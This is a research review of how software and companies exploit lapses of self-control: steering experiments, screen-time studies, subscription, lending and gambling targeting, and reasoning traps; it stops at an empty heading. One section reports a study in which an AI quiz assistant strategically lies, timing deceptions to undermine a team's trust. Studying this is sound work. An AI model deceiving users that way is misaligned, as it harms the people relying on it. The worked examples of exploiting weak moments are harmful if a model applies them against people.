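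People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the figure that Dezfouli and colleagues had reached with neural networks. The two results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that in this game one good idea about how people choose works as well as a model trained to imitate them. The learned method has the advantage of needing no such idea, and it also worked in two other games. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say exactly why their pattern appeals to people. The reason may be its predictability, a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

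Players who faced the contest's winning entry collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly averaged 28 and the rest averaged 24.6, a difference worth 3.4 cents. People may be easier to steer when so little money is at stake.

The winning entry had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which is large by the usual measure. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One likely reason for the difference is that the contest's software controlled all the information the players could base their choices on.

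### Lying to a quiz team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to trust. They put 75 students into teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of a trivia quiz with an AI assistant. In each round, the players discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how far they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so it could score more by working out whom to trust.

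For ten rounds, the assistant gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time. After that, it sometimes lied by siding with the player who had been most accurate so far when that player was wrong. Its influence came from its choice of answers, not from persuasive conversation.

Planning software timed its lies to do the most damage, using a model of how the players' trust would change. For thirteen teams this model was a neural network trained on human data, and for the other twelve it was a psychological formula based on counts of right and wrong answers. The neural network version significantly lowered the teams' scores, while the formula version had no significant effect (p = 0.12). The learned model did better than the theory here, unlike in the contest, but the models alone may not explain the difference. The two versions also had different goals, and one planned to the end of the game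 while the other looked five rounds ahead. The conference version, *Learning to Lie* (2026), describes the psychological model as not too far behind.

The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had made them lose points. Musaffar and colleagues believe the attack would largely fail in the real world. The attack depends on accurate information about who was right, which a quiz supplies after every round but most work does not.

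### From games to apps

A video app has much less control than any of these games. It can't decide by itself what a viewer will find rewarding, and the nurse can put the phone down or get a message from a friend. None of the experiments measured present bias or asked people to do something they had resolved not to do. They show that software can find and exploit regularities in how people choose, but not that it can find the minute at which the nurse will abandon her plan.

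On the other hand, an app has years of records for each user, while the steering systems had only 100 clicks or ten investments. It also has less need for an imitation of people, because it can experiment on millions of real users. Lee (2025) and 18 fellow health researchers used reinforcement learning in a consumer app for a benign purpose. They enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in a randomised trial of an algorithm that chose the content and timing of prompts to be more active. Dezfouli called his study "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2021).

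### Finding the traces of steering

If steering changes how people respond to rewards, the change might show up in records of their choices. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for this change in the two-square and space-bar games. They modelled players' choices with networks of only four units, small enough for a researcher to map how a preference moves from any starting point.

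When a player in the model keeps choosing the same square and it never pays, the player's preference drifts and then settles at a level known as a fixed point. George and colleagues found that this level was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under steering. If these are log-odds of choosing the square, they correspond to probabilities of about 44 and 75 per cent. Steered players therefore go on preferring a square that has stopped paying. That would explain why the steering system of Dezfouli and colleagues could hold people's preference with only occasional rewards. George and colleagues conclude that steering works by reshaping the whole pattern of a person's responses rather than by influencing each choice separately.

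In the space-bar game, the fixed point for the rare symbols moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these values are read as log-odds, the probability of pressing would rise from 6 to 79 per cent, but the players in the 2020 experiment made only about two extra errors each. A fixed point can exaggerate how much people's behaviour changed because it describes where the model would end up if the same symbol kept appearing for ever, which never happens in the game.

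George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they are to it, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 per cent of players resisted, and these players had started out nearly indifferent between the options. Judging by the units, susceptibility here seems to mean the change from the starting point. If so, some negative correlation would appear by chance alone, because people whose first measurement happens to be unusually low tend to score higher on the second. A reliable prediction would be equally useful to regulators who want to protect susceptible people and to companies looking for them.

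George and colleagues turn these findings into an audit, which they call deployable. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the fixed point for an unrewarded option, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the range found in people nobody was steering. This would be difficult on a real platform. Unsteered people are hard to find on an app that personalises everyone's feed. A fixed point might also drift because someone has formed a habit or taken up a new hobby. And the audit needs to know which choices earned a reward. That is easy when the reward is a smiley face worth a cent, but it is much harder to tell whether the nurse found a video of a man folding dumplings rewarding.

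## How much of people's online use do they themselves want to cut?

A viewing log can't show whether the nurse wanted to stop at twenty to eleven. Researchers can get better evidence of what people want by asking them in advance how long they want to spend on an app, offering them a lock that closes it at that point, and seeing who accepts. In an experiment with about 1,900 Americans, limits of this kind reduced time on social media and similar apps by 16 per cent. Economists estimate from the experiment that, over the long run, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the use of these apps.

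### Telling temptation from a strong liking

Someone who scrolls for two hours a night may have trouble stopping or may enjoy it. One way to find out is to offer them a commitment device, such as a lock on the app. A person who is happy with two hours has no reason to want a lock, let alone pay for one, because a lock only removes options.

Naive people won't ask for a lock either, but researchers can detect them by asking people to forecast their own use and then measuring it. If people were only bad at guessing, some would guess too high and others too low. When a whole group keeps guessing too low, temptation is a likely cause.

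Scrolling tonight can make scrolling tomorrow more appealing, much as smoking does. Researchers use a different test for this kind of habit. They pay people to use an app less for a while and then stop paying. Without a habit, people should go straight back to their old level of use, so if they keep using the app less, the break has probably weakened a habit. A habit isn't a weakness in itself, since people are glad of some of their habits. Economists call it addiction when a habit occurs together with a self-control problem.

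### Two thousand phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song applied all of these tests to 1,933 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use, and had them install an app that checked every five seconds what was open on their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

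At the start, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the rest said they used them too much. Those who said they used them too much wanted to cut their use by 34 per cent on average, which comes to about a fifth across the whole group.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. In a separate draw, 60 per cent of participants got the option to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Depending on their version of the software, people who reached a limit could extend it at once, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

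Setting a limit was optional, but 89 per cent of the people given the option set one low enough to affect them, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. If people had kept to these limits, they would have spent 53 minutes a day less on their phones. Their use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because they extended the limits, and about half of those 22 minutes went to other apps on the phone.

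Participants gave up money for the limits, valuing three more weeks of access to them at $4.20 on average. People might say they want to cut down because it sounds respectable, but that would not explain why they gave up money. Participants also chose between the bonus and fixed payments of various sizes. Someone who expects to earn $50 from the bonus would normally do better to take a fixed $50, which comes without conditions. Yet 24 per cent said they had wanted the bonus as an incentive to use their phones less, even if it meant less money.

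These choices largely remove the objection that regret about screen time is only self-reported. But they probably overstate everyday demand for limits, because the surveys guided people through setting them. Only 5 per cent had used an app to limit their phone use before the surveys.

Participants' forecasts were fairly accurate. People with neither limits nor a bonus used the apps for about six minutes a day, or 4 per cent, more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and offered rewards for accuracy. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms, the group was mostly sophisticated and a little naive.

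### From 24 minutes to 48

While the bonus lasted, people who could earn it used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than those who couldn't. They used them for 19 minutes less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues use these figures to estimate habit separately from temptation. In their model, each person has a stock of habit, which grows with use and fades with time:

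next stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

Here ρ (rho) is the share that survives from one three-week period to the next. Each extra minute in the stock adds λ (lambda) minutes to daily use. A 56-minute cut in one period should therefore reduce use in the next by λ × ρ × 56. The actual reduction was 19 minutes, so λ × ρ is about 0.34. The 12-minute reduction in the following period combines what remains of the 56-minute cut with the effect of the 19-minute one:

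λ × ρ² × 56 + λ × ρ × 19 = 12

This gives a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15.

People with perfect self-control would also use the apps less if paid to, and their habits would also weaken. But they would have no reason to set time limits, so the estimate of temptation comes from the limits. In the first three weeks, access to limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A payment of $2.50 an hour had reduced it by 56 minutes, so temptation is, in proportion, about as strong as a payment of $1.09 for every hour spent on the apps.

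Temptation here means any urge people feel in the moment but would not endorse in advance. Present bias and weak control over desire would both make people want limits, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Habit then increases the effect of temptation on use. An extra minute of daily use in one period directly adds 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after and smaller amounts later, for a total of 0.49. Those minutes strengthen the habit too, so each minute that temptation adds to daily use eventually becomes 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or about 1.96 minutes. The 24.3 minutes that temptation adds directly therefore grow to about 48, which is 31 per cent of the 153 minutes of daily use.

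The 48-minute figure is a projection. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to money. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which seems unlikely because people kept extending them. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations give figures above 31 per cent.

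The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. It cautions that the participants were volunteers, that the pandemic had raised screen time, and that short videos have become far more popular since. Nobody in the study was under 18, so it doesn't measure the problem among younger teenagers.

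### Is it addiction?

*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder. A behaviour can qualify as an addictive disorder without involving a drug, since the American manual recognises gambling disorder. But clinicians look for several symptoms together, including cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

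The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults and concluded that most excessive Instagram use comes from habit, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. About 18 per cent at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms consistent with possible addiction, Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction* reports. In *Digital Addiction*, 41 per cent of participants often or always had at least one sign of severe phone addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Counting people with a single sign gives a much higher figure than counting only those with the full set of symptoms.

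Calling heavy social media use an addiction may itself do harm. Anderson and Wood found that thinking of it this way led people to blame both themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). They also counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

The evidence from time limits doesn't depend on people having a clinical disorder, because people without one can still use an app more than they want to. But Anderson and Wood's explanation raises a difficulty, because someone who opens Instagram automatically whenever they pick up their phone, without craving it, might also want a time limit. The limits show a gap between what people plan and what they do, but craving may be only part of the cause.

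### What people gain by stopping

If people overuse a platform, leaving it might make them feel better. The largest trials so far found that it does, but only slightly. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, they asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

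Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. This is roughly as if 4 in every 100 people moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The effects are 22 and 15 per cent as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

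Seven earlier trials found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. The largest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of only 140 people, and the new trials are a reason to be wary of large effects found in small samples.

The effects were probably small partly because people mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but reduced their total phone time by only 9 minutes.

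Quitting removes the use people want as well as the use they don't. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, a user can watch nine unwanted videos in a session and still be better off than if they had stayed away. Paying people to cut down is a better test of the hours they could do without. In *Digital Addiction*, the bonus for cutting down improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but it had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

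The experiments therefore confirm the objection that effects on wellbeing are often small. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can use a platform more than they would like and still be glad to have it.

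These results may not apply everywhere. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* that most research uses samples from the United States and Western Europe. They have run pilot experiments with 894 people in three countries and are planning a global experiment. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that social media use has a stronger link with how people rate their lives in English-speaking countries and Western Europe than elsewhere. That link is a correlation, and correlations can mislead here. When the researchers who ran the Facebook and Instagram trials applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, some estimates pointed in the wrong direction.

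### The algorithm or the company

Closing an account removes friends, news and adverts along with the recommender, so these trials can't show which of them made the difference. Friends alone can keep people on a platform they would rather be without. Allcott and colleagues discuss work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that social media seems to benefit users until the harm to people who stay off it is counted. A student may use Instagram only because her classmates do, and wish that it didn't exist. She wants everyone to leave, and a lock on her own phone would only shut her out, so her problem isn't weak self-control and doesn't explain the demand for time limits.

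The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because it used tweets from accounts each person had chosen to follow as a baseline. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than these, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. However, people rated only the algorithm's political picks lower than the baseline, and rated its selection as a whole slightly higher. The audit is therefore evidence against some of the algorithm's choices, but it gives little support to the idea that people reject most of what the algorithm shows them.

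Answers like these depend on how well people know what they want. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned the DVD unwatched four months later, but eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight. A sincere stated wish can still be a poor guide to what someone would enjoy on a weekday evening. The audit's questions were also about tweets rather than time, and someone may be happy with every tweet in a feed and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier.

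The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues changed people's feeds while leaving them on the platform. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement, but turning it off had a mild effect that was not statistically significant, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). Habit might explain the difference. The recommender's earlier choices might also explain it, because they influence whom people follow and so still shape a feed of followed accounts. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own audit.

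Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people use it in the moment but would reject it when choosing in advance. None of these experiments applied that test to autoplay or to a recommender. Researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with and without the feature, then compare how much of the next day's use each group chooses to block.

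## How do sellers and gambling firms profit from predicting weak moments?

Customers who misjudge their own future behaviour also misjudge what a contract will cost them, and a company can profit from the mistake. It can do this without data about individuals. Gyms and credit card companies profited from customers' good intentions long before viewing logs existed. Behavioural data can help a company predict which customers will fail to carry out their plans, and when.

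A gym visit might require effort worth 4 on the day and bring health benefits worth 6 later. Someone who gives everything after the present half its weight (β = 0.5) plans to go, because in advance the visit is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. On the day, the effort is no longer discounted, so the visit is worth 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 and they stay at home. If they are naive and expect to go ten times a month, they will agree to a membership fee of up to 20, due at the end of the month. The gym collects this fee even though they never go, whereas it would earn nothing from them if it charged by the visit.

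The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out the general theory in a 2004 paper, *Contract Design and Self-Control*. When the unpleasant part of a service comes first, as with exercise, naive customers overestimate how much they will use it, so a company does well to charge a high fixed fee and little per visit. When the pleasure comes first, as with gambling, they underestimate their use, so the company does better with a low upfront fee and a high price per use.

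*Overestimating Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) examined the contracts and daily attendance of 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members with a flat monthly fee paid more than $17 per visit on average, although they could have paid $10 a visit. In the version published in 2006, people on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the freedom to cancel, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a year. Some members may have chosen the flat fee to commit themselves to exercising, since it makes each further visit free, but that doesn't explain the second result.

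### Six now or ten later

Suppose a subscription costs 4 a month, is now worthless to the customer, and takes effort equivalent to 6 to cancel. Cancelling next month would take the same effort and add one more fee, but a customer with β = 0.5 gives future effort and fees only half weight. They therefore compare 6 now with 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 5 later, and postpone. The comparison is the same every month, so after a year they have paid 48 in fees to avoid effort equivalent to 6.

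A naive customer delays whenever β × (effort + fee) is smaller than the effort, which means whenever:

β < effort / (effort + fee)

| Effort of cancelling | Monthly fee | Naive customers delay if β is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.3 |

Making cancellation harder traps more people, while raising the fee lets some of them go, because another month then costs too much to ignore.

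A sophisticated customer pays for one unwanted month at most. With β = 0.5, they would accept delaying cancellation by one month but not by two, which would weigh 0.5 × (6 + 8) = 7. If they foresee that they would put off cancelling again next month, they cancel today. The trap works only on people who keep believing they will cancel next month.

Sellers also profit from the many people who forget what they subscribe to. In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney found that cancellations jump when a bank replaces a customer's payment card and the customer has to enter new details to keep a subscription. They estimated that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the service. Card records don't show whether people forgot a subscription or kept putting off cancelling it.

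### Amazon's cancellation pages

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon in 2023 over its paid membership, Prime. The FTC (2025) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. According to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after the poem about the long siege of Troy, and customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to cancel.

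Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon and the FTC settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of the jury trial. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). It must also describe enrolment and cancellation clearly. The company maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*, 2025).

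Amazon's own documents weaken that defence. The FTC quoted a remark in them that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" (TV Technology, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*). But the allegations are that enrolment was unclear and cancelling was tedious, not that Amazon used a system to estimate anyone's self-control. Some of these customers may have been deceived rather than slow to cancel, because they never knew they had joined.

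### How much dark patterns change

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes people into decisions they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered about 2,000 American adults a dubious identity-protection plan and randomly varied how hard it was to refuse. When accepting and declining were equally easy, 11.3 per cent accepted. A mild dark pattern, which labelled acceptance as recommended and added extra screens before people could refuse, raised acceptance to 25.8 per cent. An aggressive version, which also made people sit through pages about identity theft, raised it to 41.9 per cent.

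Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the design itself must account for most of the extra 14.5 and 30.6 percentage points. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation might prefer the mild one. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. The experiment didn't adapt the screens to individuals, so it shows how much a company can gain without personal data, but not how much more the company could gain by using it.

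### Penalties for people who expect to pay on time

Lending shows more clearly why a company would want to know a customer's β. Suppose a borrower must repay 100 at the end of the month, but can delay by another month if he repays a larger sum. With β = 0.5, he will give the later payment half the weight of an immediate one, so he will delay if the larger sum is below 200. But he believes his β will be 0.6, so he expects to delay only if the sum is below 167. If the lender sets it at 195, the borrower signs the contract expecting to pay 100 and ends up paying 195.

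Someone who expects a β of 0.52 can be led into paying the same penalty, because 0.52 × 195 is about 101, so paying on time still looks better in advance. Misjudging one's own β slightly can therefore cost as much as misjudging it badly.

*Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Koszegi, 2010) analyses such contracts under competition. Lenders attract borrowers with cheap basic terms and recover the money through large penalties for delay. Borrowers who don't fully foresee their own behaviour borrow too much, pay the penalties and end up much worse off. Competition doesn't protect them, because they compare lenders on the basic terms. In the model, banning large penalties for postponing small repayments can make people better off.

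Heidhues and Koszegi cite some evidence from payday loans. Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman found that most payday borrowers eventually default, but only after paying a lot to keep the loan going. A borrower who foresaw the default would have stopped paying sooner. In their calculations, Skiba and Tobacman could explain the delay only if borrowers were present-biased and only partly aware of it.

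A penalty of 195 doesn't work on a borrower whose β really is 0.6, who pays on time because 0.6 × 195 = 117. A lender who can't tell this borrower from a naive one has to choose one penalty for both, while a lender with good predictions can set one for each. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Koszegi (2017) studied companies that base their offers on information about how naive a customer is. They found that this practice never benefits some people without harming others, and that it can harm some without benefiting anyone. It also often lowers total welfare where ordinary price discrimination, such as charging keener customers more, would not. A company that knows a customer is naive has more reason to offer a wasteful contract, as long as the customer's mistake makes it profitable.

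### Which customer, and which evening

In practice, a company doesn't need to estimate β. Suppose a free trial costs it 3 per person, and each person who forgets or delays cancelling pays 48. If 5 in 100 people fail to cancel in time, giving everyone the trial loses 0.6 per person (3 − 0.05 × 48). If a model trained on past customers finds a group in which 20 in 100 fail to cancel in time, the trial earns 6.6 per person in that group. The model needs only records of who kept paying for things they didn't use, and it works equally well whether those customers were present-biased, forgetful or rich enough not to mind the charge.

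The timing of an offer can determine whether a customer accepts it. Suppose a bet will cost a customer 12 later, in money and regret, and brings 5 in immediate excitement on an ordinary evening but 7 while their team is playing. If the customer gives later consequences half weight (β = 0.5), they refuse on the ordinary evening (5 − 6 = −1) and accept during the match (7 − 6 = 1). The day before, they would have rejected both bets, because the excitement would also have been in the future and given half weight. A bookmaker can therefore make a sale by sending the offer during the match, and the customer's earlier bets may be enough to suggest when to send it.

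These examples show why such targeting would pay. They aren't evidence that a particular company does it.

### Products that look better than they are

More data can also help customers, and Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) work out when it does in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. In their model, customers misjudge quality rather than lack self-control. A platform offers a customer one product at a time, each worth either 1 or 0. The customer eventually recognises most worthless products through bad experiences, but some are "glossy", meaning that attractive features or delayed costs hide their low quality for a while. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that give new players early success and then sell them extras.

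The platform charges whatever the customer thinks the product is worth on average. Without data, it knows no more than the customer does, so the price is fair and the customer breaks even over many purchases. With data on similar customers, the platform can tell which products are glossy, and customers don't realise that it knows.

Suppose that out of every four products, two are good and worth 1, while the other two are worthless, one plainly bad and one bad but glossy. A customer will initially pay 0.50 for any of the four. If no bad news arrives for a long time, the customer rules out the plainly bad product and will pay up to about 0.67. A platform that offers the glossy product can therefore sell something worthless at a rising price for as long as the gloss lasts. If the platform instead offers a product that it knows isn't glossy, the customer initially pays 0.50 for a two-in-three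 chance of a good product, and gains 0.17 on average. But there is a one-in-three chance that the product is bad, in which case sales eventually stop.

The product the platform prefers to sell depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, customers soon stop paying for the glossy product, so the platform earns more by steering them towards a good one. In that case, data raises both the platform's profits and customers' welfare. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform favours the worthless product, and customers lose more than the platform gains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove these results for gloss that fades fast enough or slowly enough, but don't say what happens in between.

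A wider choice of products can leave customers worse off when gloss, the surface appeal that makes a product seem better than it is, lasts. If the platform already has enough products and customers can't see much difference between them at first, adding another increases the chance that it has a glossy one to promote.

In the model, all the harm depends on customers not knowing what the platform knows. If they did know, they could treat any offer other than the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer use its information against them. Acemoglu and colleagues don't test the model on data from a real platform. They mention related theoretical work by Liu and colleagues, in which sharing data helps people find products they want but also helps companies exploit temptation.

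### The profile of a problem gambler

A lawsuit in England made public part of Sky Betting and Gaming's profiling. The claimant, known only as RTM, calls himself a "recovering online gambling addict" (UK Human Rights Blog, *Gambling with Consent*, 2025). He sued over his dealings with the company between 2017 and early 2019, alleging that its targeted marketing made him gamble and lose more.

The company held about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. It used them to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do. One model estimated how likely customers who bet outside matches were to also start betting during them. The marketing team also tracked how customers responded to its campaigns and used the results in later ones.

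According to Computer Weekly's report *High Court*, the trial judge found that the company's modelling identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system for stopping marketing to people at risk, but it never rated his risk high enough to stop marketing to him. Its financial thresholds were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Company witnesses accepted that some of the most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm. A model that predicts spending could therefore pick out people with a gambling problem even if it doesn't measure self-control.

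In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM, finding that his gambling problem had left him unable to consent freely enough to the marketing and the use of his data. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It held that consent depends on what a customer communicates, typically by ticking a box, and on the circumstances in which the company asks, not on the customer's state of mind. The trial judge had accepted that RTM "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it", but in the appeal judges' view a craving doesn't invalidate consent.

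The Court of Appeal also found no evidence that the company had used cookies to produce the emails, phone calls and offers RTM complained about. The company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. The trial judge had not found that the company had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler. Computer Weekly reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, reprimanded the company in 2024 over its use of advertising cookies in a later period, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

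The case documents that a company predicted betting and marketed to a man who could not control his gambling. It doesn't establish that the company measured his loss of control, or that its messages caused his losses, since the High Court left compensation for later. RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the appeal judgment, suggested that such a claim might succeed if a company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised a customer's ability to choose. RTM also asked the UK Supreme Court to decide whether consent has a subjective element, and in September 2026 the court granted him permission to appeal in part, according to its *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026).

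## How can a person's own reasoning be turned against their interests?

People can reason their way into something they would have refused at the outset, without being forced or lied to, if they start from a point where each next step seems right. A man with a failing gearbox might keep paying for repairs without any prompting, because each one seems thrifty given the repairs before it. A garage that wanted his money could encourage him by truthfully reminding him how much he had already spent.

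Researchers have long studied four ways a person's reasoning can work against their interests: circular preferences, sunk costs, the desire to be consistent, and beliefs in which doubt counts as proof. The evidence for some of these is weaker than their fame suggests.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They own A, and a trader offers to swap it for C for a fee of $1. They accept, since they prefer C. They then pay another $1 to swap C for B, and a third $1 to swap B for A. They now have A again and $3 less, although every trade gave them something they liked better.

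Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published this argument, now known as the money pump, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (1955). Their victim, Mr S., can become a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He would give up $500 to rise one rank but not $1,000 to rise two. His preferences form a circle because he decides some comparisons by rank and others by salary.

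Amos Tversky produced circular preferences in the laboratory for *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly from one to the next while the chance of winning rose slightly. Between neighbouring gambles the chances looked much the same, so people chose the larger prize. Between gambles far apart in the series, they chose the better chance of winning. But Tversky ran the main experiment on only eight of 18 students, whom he picked because a first session suggested they would choose this way. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober collected new choices for *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and almost all of these were consistent with preferences that vary from moment to moment but never form a circle.

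For a money pump to work, the victim would also have to keep trading without noticing the losses. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who had chosen one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. They lost money in each round of trades and corrected themselves within a few rounds. The money pump is therefore more useful as a test of whether someone's preferences are consistent than as a description of how sellers make money. The cycle might last longer if months passed between trades and nobody added up the fees.

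### One more bet to get even

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person cannot get back, so it is no reason to carry on. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer arranged for 60 buyers of a theatre season ticket to be randomly charged the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers attended an average of 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

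Later results are mixed. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people to imagine having a ticket for a big football match on a freezing day. People were slightly more willing to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if it had been free. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold water disinfectant door to door in Zambia and gave some buyers a surprise discount after they had agreed to a price. The amount people paid had no clear effect on whether they used the disinfectant.

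Gamblers who chase their losses can take such reasoning to an extreme. A roulette player bets 10 on red, loses, and bets 20 to win back the 10 and gain another 10. If that fails they bet 40, then 80, reasoning each time that one win will recover everything they have lost. On a wheel with a single zero, a player willing to make up to six bets this way finishes 10 ahead in about 98 attempts out of 100. In the other two they lose all six bets and are down 630, so the average result is a loss of 1.74. Few people would agree at the start to risk 630 to win 10, but the player never faces that choice because they decide on one bet at a time.

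People seem to chase their losses mainly before they have had to pay them. In *The Realization Effect*, Alex Imas (2016) found that people who had lost money on a series of lotteries took more risk in the next one, but took less if they first had to hand over the cash they had lost. Christoph Merkle and colleagues replicated the result in 2021, though only for lotteries with a small chance of a large prize. An online casino shows losses as a falling balance and never asks for cash, which may help to keep players chasing their losses.

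### From a small yes to a large one

For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked the women to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of women who had received no earlier call. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

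Each group had only 36 women. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of similar experiments in 1983, they found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

Sticking to what one has said is usually a good habit, and people could hardly plan without it. But it misleads them when they are asked for something different from what they agreed to earlier. For example, someone who has answered questions about soap may feel they should also let six strangers go through their cupboards, although answering the questions gave them no reason to.

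### When doubt counts as proof

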